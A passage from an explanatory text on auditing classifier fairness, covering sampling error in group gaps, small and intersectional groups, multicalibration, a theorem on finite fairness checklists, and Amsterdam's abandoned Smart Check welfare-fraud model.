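They measured the FPR gap as the younger group's rate minus the older group's, first with the employers' decisions as labels and then with repaired labels. To repair the labels, they estimated how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to choose which younger applicants would lose a callback and which older applicants would gain one, stopping when the two groups' callback rates were equal.

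| Classifier and training data | Test labels | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original | Employers' decisions | 0.038 |
| Random forest, resampled | Employers' decisions | −0.031 |
| Random forest, resampled | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Neural network, resampled | Repaired | 0.095 |
| Random forest, repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

Resampling seemed to overcorrect and favour older applicants when judged by the employers' decisions, but it still favoured younger ones when judged by repaired labels. Sariola and colleagues highlight an absolute disparity of about 10%, which is the neural network's gap of 9.5 percentage points. The random forest's gap was less than half as large, and repairing the training labels as well reduced it by 60%.

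The exact sizes are less certain than the general problem, because the repaired labels are estimates and nobody knows which individual applicants lost a callback because of their age. The published procedure also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated disadvantage, although the stated aim is to help those for whom age was decisive. This may be an error in the write-up, but it affects the measured gap. Comparing selection rates would be a useful check, because the résumés were designed to be equally good and the comparison would not depend on the repaired labels.

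Auditors can also test how the classifier treats similar people by sending it matched applications, which requires no outcome data. A difference in its responses doesn't prove that the training labels were biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model trained on unbiased labels can still fail such a test.

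## Sampling error, small groups and changing populations

Even when an audit has the correct label for everyone, the gaps it measures are estimates, because it covers a sample of people and the classifier will be used on others. Part of any measured gap may be due to chance, especially when one group is small.

### How noisy a gap is

Suppose the college audits Classifier 1 on 1,000 applicants from group A and only 200 from group B. About 500 of those from A would finish the course, and about 40 of those from B. The true TPR is 0.80 in both groups. The standard error of the measured TPR gap, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true gap, is

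√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = √(0.00032 + 0.00400) = 0.066

A measured gap of 0.10 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 finishers in B. Adding any number of applicants from A could lower the standard error only to 0.063, while doubling the finishers from B would lower it to 0.048. The precision of a gap depends mainly on its smallest denominator, and the metrics have different denominators:

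| Gap | People counted in A | People counted in B | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,000 | 200 | 0.037 | ±7 points |
| TPR | 500 | 40 | 0.066 | ±13 points |
| FPR | 500 | 160 | 0.036 | ±7 points |
| Precision | 500 | 64 | 0.065 | ±13 points |
| FOR | 500 | 136 | 0.027 | ±5 points |

The TPR gap is imprecise because few people in B would finish, and the precision gap because the classifier selects few people from B.

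An auditor has to estimate the true rates from a sample. If the classifier selects 400 of the 500 finishers in A and 28 of the 40 in B, the TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70, and the standard error of the gap is 0.075. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.05 to 0.25, so the audit is consistent with both equal TPRs and a gap as large as 0.25.

A non-significant gap is therefore not evidence that the true gap is small. To show that the gap is within 5 points, we need a confidence interval that lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, an interval that narrow would take about 480 finishers from B, or 2,400 applicants.

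### Very small groups

The formula is unreliable when a group has only a few people. If the classifier selects all five finishers in a group, the measured TPR is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap, which recalculates a metric on many random resamples of the data, also gives zero, because every resample contains only selected finishers. The Wilson interval gives a more believable range of 0.57 to 1. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses Wilson intervals for rates such as the TPR and lets the user set a minimum group size.

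*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary formula for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method first treats every possible set of rates as equally likely, then updates those likelihoods with the observed counts. It then draws many plausible pairs of rates and reports the middle 95% of the gaps between them.

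They also calculate how small a group can be before a test becomes pointless. If a classifier rejects 90% of everyone, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. At that rate, all 35 people in a group would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common rule that flags any selection-rate gap above 10 percentage points. They split the COMPAS and Adult data at random 20 times and trained a new model each time. For one small group in COMPAS, the rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test never did. For one large group in Adult, the gap was below 10 points but statistically significant. Their test is more consistent, but almost any classifier will pass it if the group is small enough, so the interval for the gap is more useful than the pass-or-fail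 result.

Intervals can also leave out some of the uncertainty. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates fairness adjustments to early warning systems that vendors control, and gives bootstrap intervals for every group, including a group of only 42 people whose gender is unknown. It resamples the test data but keeps each adjusted model fixed, so the intervals don't show how much the rates would change if the vendor retrained the model.

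### When group membership is unknown

Many organisations don't record race, so auditors estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group from their name and address. Errors in these estimates can distort the measured gap, however large the sample is. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of actual positives and true positive rates (TPRs) of 0.80 and 0.60, and the auditor puts a random 20% of each group's actual positives in the other group. The measured TPRs would be 0.76 and 0.64, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 12. If the mistakes are not random, the gap can also grow.

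*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives formulas for the error that probabilities of group membership introduce, and recalculates that error under different assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. The error is fairly small for two widely used methods that estimate each group's size well. It can be substantial when the average probability of belonging to a group is far from the group's true share.

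### Why summaries over many groups exaggerate

Sampling noise makes measured absolute gaps too large on average, because it can't push them below zero. In the college's audit, the true TPR gap is zero, but the measured absolute gap would average about 5 points. The problem grows when an auditor reports the largest difference among many groups, because noise has usually raised the highest measured rate and lowered the lowest.

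Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of differences across groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance, and found that all six were too high on average. In one of their simulations, 5,000 people fall into 100 groups of 50, and the model is right about 80% of the people in every group. The true difference is zero, but the best and worst groups would typically appear to be about 28 percentage points apart.

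This can mislead anyone comparing attributes. A model may appear more biased by language than by age merely because the data contain 40 languages but only 15 age groups.

The variance is the easiest summary to correct, because

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

In the simulation, the last term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. Subtracting an estimate of this term gives a variance estimate that is correct on average. Lum and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

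A bootstrap interval needs a second correction. Each resample is drawn from measured rates that already contain noise, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each resample. They tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of four cases and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

| Groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
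|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

For a classifier trained on the Adult data, the variation in true positive rate across five racial groups and across eight age groups was statistically significant without a correction. With two corrections, the intervals for both race and age included zero.

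The method works poorly for the smallest groups. In a group of one, the measured rate is always 0 or 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and the method subtracts nothing, even though the rate is almost entirely noise. Some combinations of race and age in the Adult data contain only one person. Dropping such groups would avoid the problem, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise already marginalised people.

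### Passing for each attribute but not for combinations

Small groups are hard to avoid, because a classifier can treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating Black women very differently from Black men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with four groups of equal size. The classifier selects all the Black men and white women, and nobody else:

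| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by gender each find no gap. If half the people in each of the four combinations of race and gender have label 1, the error rates also show no gap by race or by gender. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that common fairness methods often pass tests on single attributes but leave substantial violations for combinations of those attributes.

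Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 5,000 people would average fewer than five per combination. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a noisy rate in a tiny group has little effect. But if a classifier selects half of all people and nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap is only 0.005. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that this weighting can leave small groups unprotected.

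An auditor also cannot require equal rates for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as "Black and female". They prove that even then, finding the group with the worst violation can be computationally intractable. The task is equivalent to the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance in noisy data. Standard learning methods often solve that problem in practice, so they can also be used to search for mistreated groups.

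Kearns and colleagues built this search into training, as a game between two programs:

1. The Auditor finds the group with the largest weighted gap in FPR.
2. The Learner finds a classifier that makes few errors while being penalised for the gaps found so far.
3. They repeat this many times, and the result is a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers.

On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, the mixture had approximately equal FPRs for every group that the Auditor could define by a weighted sum of the attributes, and its predictions were still useful. But searching so many groups will also turn up gaps that are due to chance, so an auditor should choose the suspicious group using one part of the data and measure its gap on another.

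### Calibration for overlapping groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration in a similar way. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, in each group, the share of people with label 1 at each score is close to that score. The groups can overlap and can be defined using any recorded features, not just race or gender.

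For example, suppose the college gives everyone in group B a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. The score is calibrated for B as a whole. But 100 of the 1,000 applicants have excellent marks, and 80 of them would finish. If "applicants from B with excellent marks" is in the collection, the score is no longer acceptable. The college can correct it step by step:

1. Among the 100 applicants with excellent marks, 80% would finish, so their score rises to 0.8.
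2. Of the 900 people in B who still have a score of 0.2, only 120 would finish, so their score falls to 0.13.
3. The college continues until no group in the collection has a noticeable error at any score.

Each correction moves scores closer to the observed frequencies, which reduces the squared error. Multicalibration therefore essentially does not reduce accuracy, unlike most fairness constraints. It also makes discriminating with calibrated scores harder, such as when a bank scores applicants only by zip code. It protects only groups that are in the collection and that the data can identify.

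The number of groups matters less than their size. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number of people needed by 64. They then improve this bound.

The collection leaves out groups that nobody could identify in advance, so Hu's objection that only a perfect score can be calibrated for every group does not apply here. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecaster gave the sunny days in the first city a higher chance of rain than those in the second, but nobody could have identified the sunny days beforehand.

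### The finite-checklist theorem

Adding more groups and criteria to an audit cannot make it complete. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a classifier that satisfies every criterion on a finite list violates some other criterion if the two groups' data still differ.

In the theorem, a criterion assigns a number to each possible set of features and requires the average to be the same in both groups. If the number is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else, the average is the selection rate. Suppose the college knows only which of four bands an applicant's marks fall into:

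| | Lowest band | Second | Third | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Difference | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

If the college admits the top two bands, it selects 50% of each group. With the bands numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 2.5 in both groups. But 60% of group A is in the highest or lowest band, compared with 40% of group B, so the bands don't satisfy a criterion that requires this share to be equal.

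The proof treats the row of differences as a vector, δ. Each criterion is also a vector, and it holds when its dot product with δ is zero. Even if every criterion on the list holds, δ itself can be added as a new criterion. The dot product of δ with itself is the square of its length, which is positive whenever the groups differ, so the new criterion fails. The full proof uses a kernel to represent features with infinitely many values as vectors. The same argument works for error rates if the comparison covers only people with the same label.

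How much a checklist of fairness criteria can miss depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated which criteria would capture the most variation in the features. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the best two was too small to measure, but those two were chosen by calculation and were not familiar criteria such as equal TPRs.

"Residual unfairness", Matsui Smola and Smola's term for the remaining difference, seems too broad. The failed criterion in the example compares applicants' marks and doesn't involve the college's decisions, so it would fail even if the college admitted everyone. The theorem shows that a finite checklist can't prove that two groups have the same data, but the groups can differ without the classifier treating anyone unfairly.

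A missing criterion matters when it describes how the classifier treats people. In Kearns and colleagues' example, the missing criterion compares Black women's chances of selection with Black men's. Matsui Smola and Smola want designers to choose criteria for the people affected. In hiring, for example, they think the priority might be to select the same share of each group, while in the courts it might be to make mistakes equally often for each group.

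### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud trial

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector shows how a model can pass a fairness test and fail the same test soon afterwards. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

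The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. Label 1 means an application is worth investigating, so a false positive puts someone through a needless investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations (*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, Pulitzer Center, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). More than half of the training cases had label 1, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

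Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of false positives divided by the number of people in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought comparing precision focused too narrowly on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the rates for the first model, and the base rates below follow from them.

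| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70% more likely according to the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were worse off on precision, because a larger share of those flagged had done nothing wrong. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

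To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases it did the opposite. In tests on past applications, the reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive share. But the precision gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the FPR gap between parents and other applicants, two groups the city had not compared.

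Before the pilot, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, and the register to April to July. This time the model favoured different groups:

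| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, tests | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Gender wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because label 1 was far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

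Chance may have contributed to the difference between women and men. If the 1,600 applications were split evenly between the two groups, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would not be statistically significant. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would be barely significant.

A change in who applied could also have reversed the nationality gap, because a group's false positive share equals (1 − base rate) × FPR. Suppose the reweighted model had an FPR of 25% for Dutch applicants and 33% for others. With the earlier base rates of 47% and 60%, about 13% of each group would be wrongly flagged. If the base rates among new applicants were 10% and 40%, the same FPRs would give shares of 22.5% for Dutch applicants and 19.8% for others. A confidence interval from the earlier test would not have covered this change, because it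 is valid only if future applicants resemble past ones.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about another year to test and refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

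Some critics had opposed the project from the start. In 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city to abandon it, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model biased against migrant women, or against those in particular postal codes. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.
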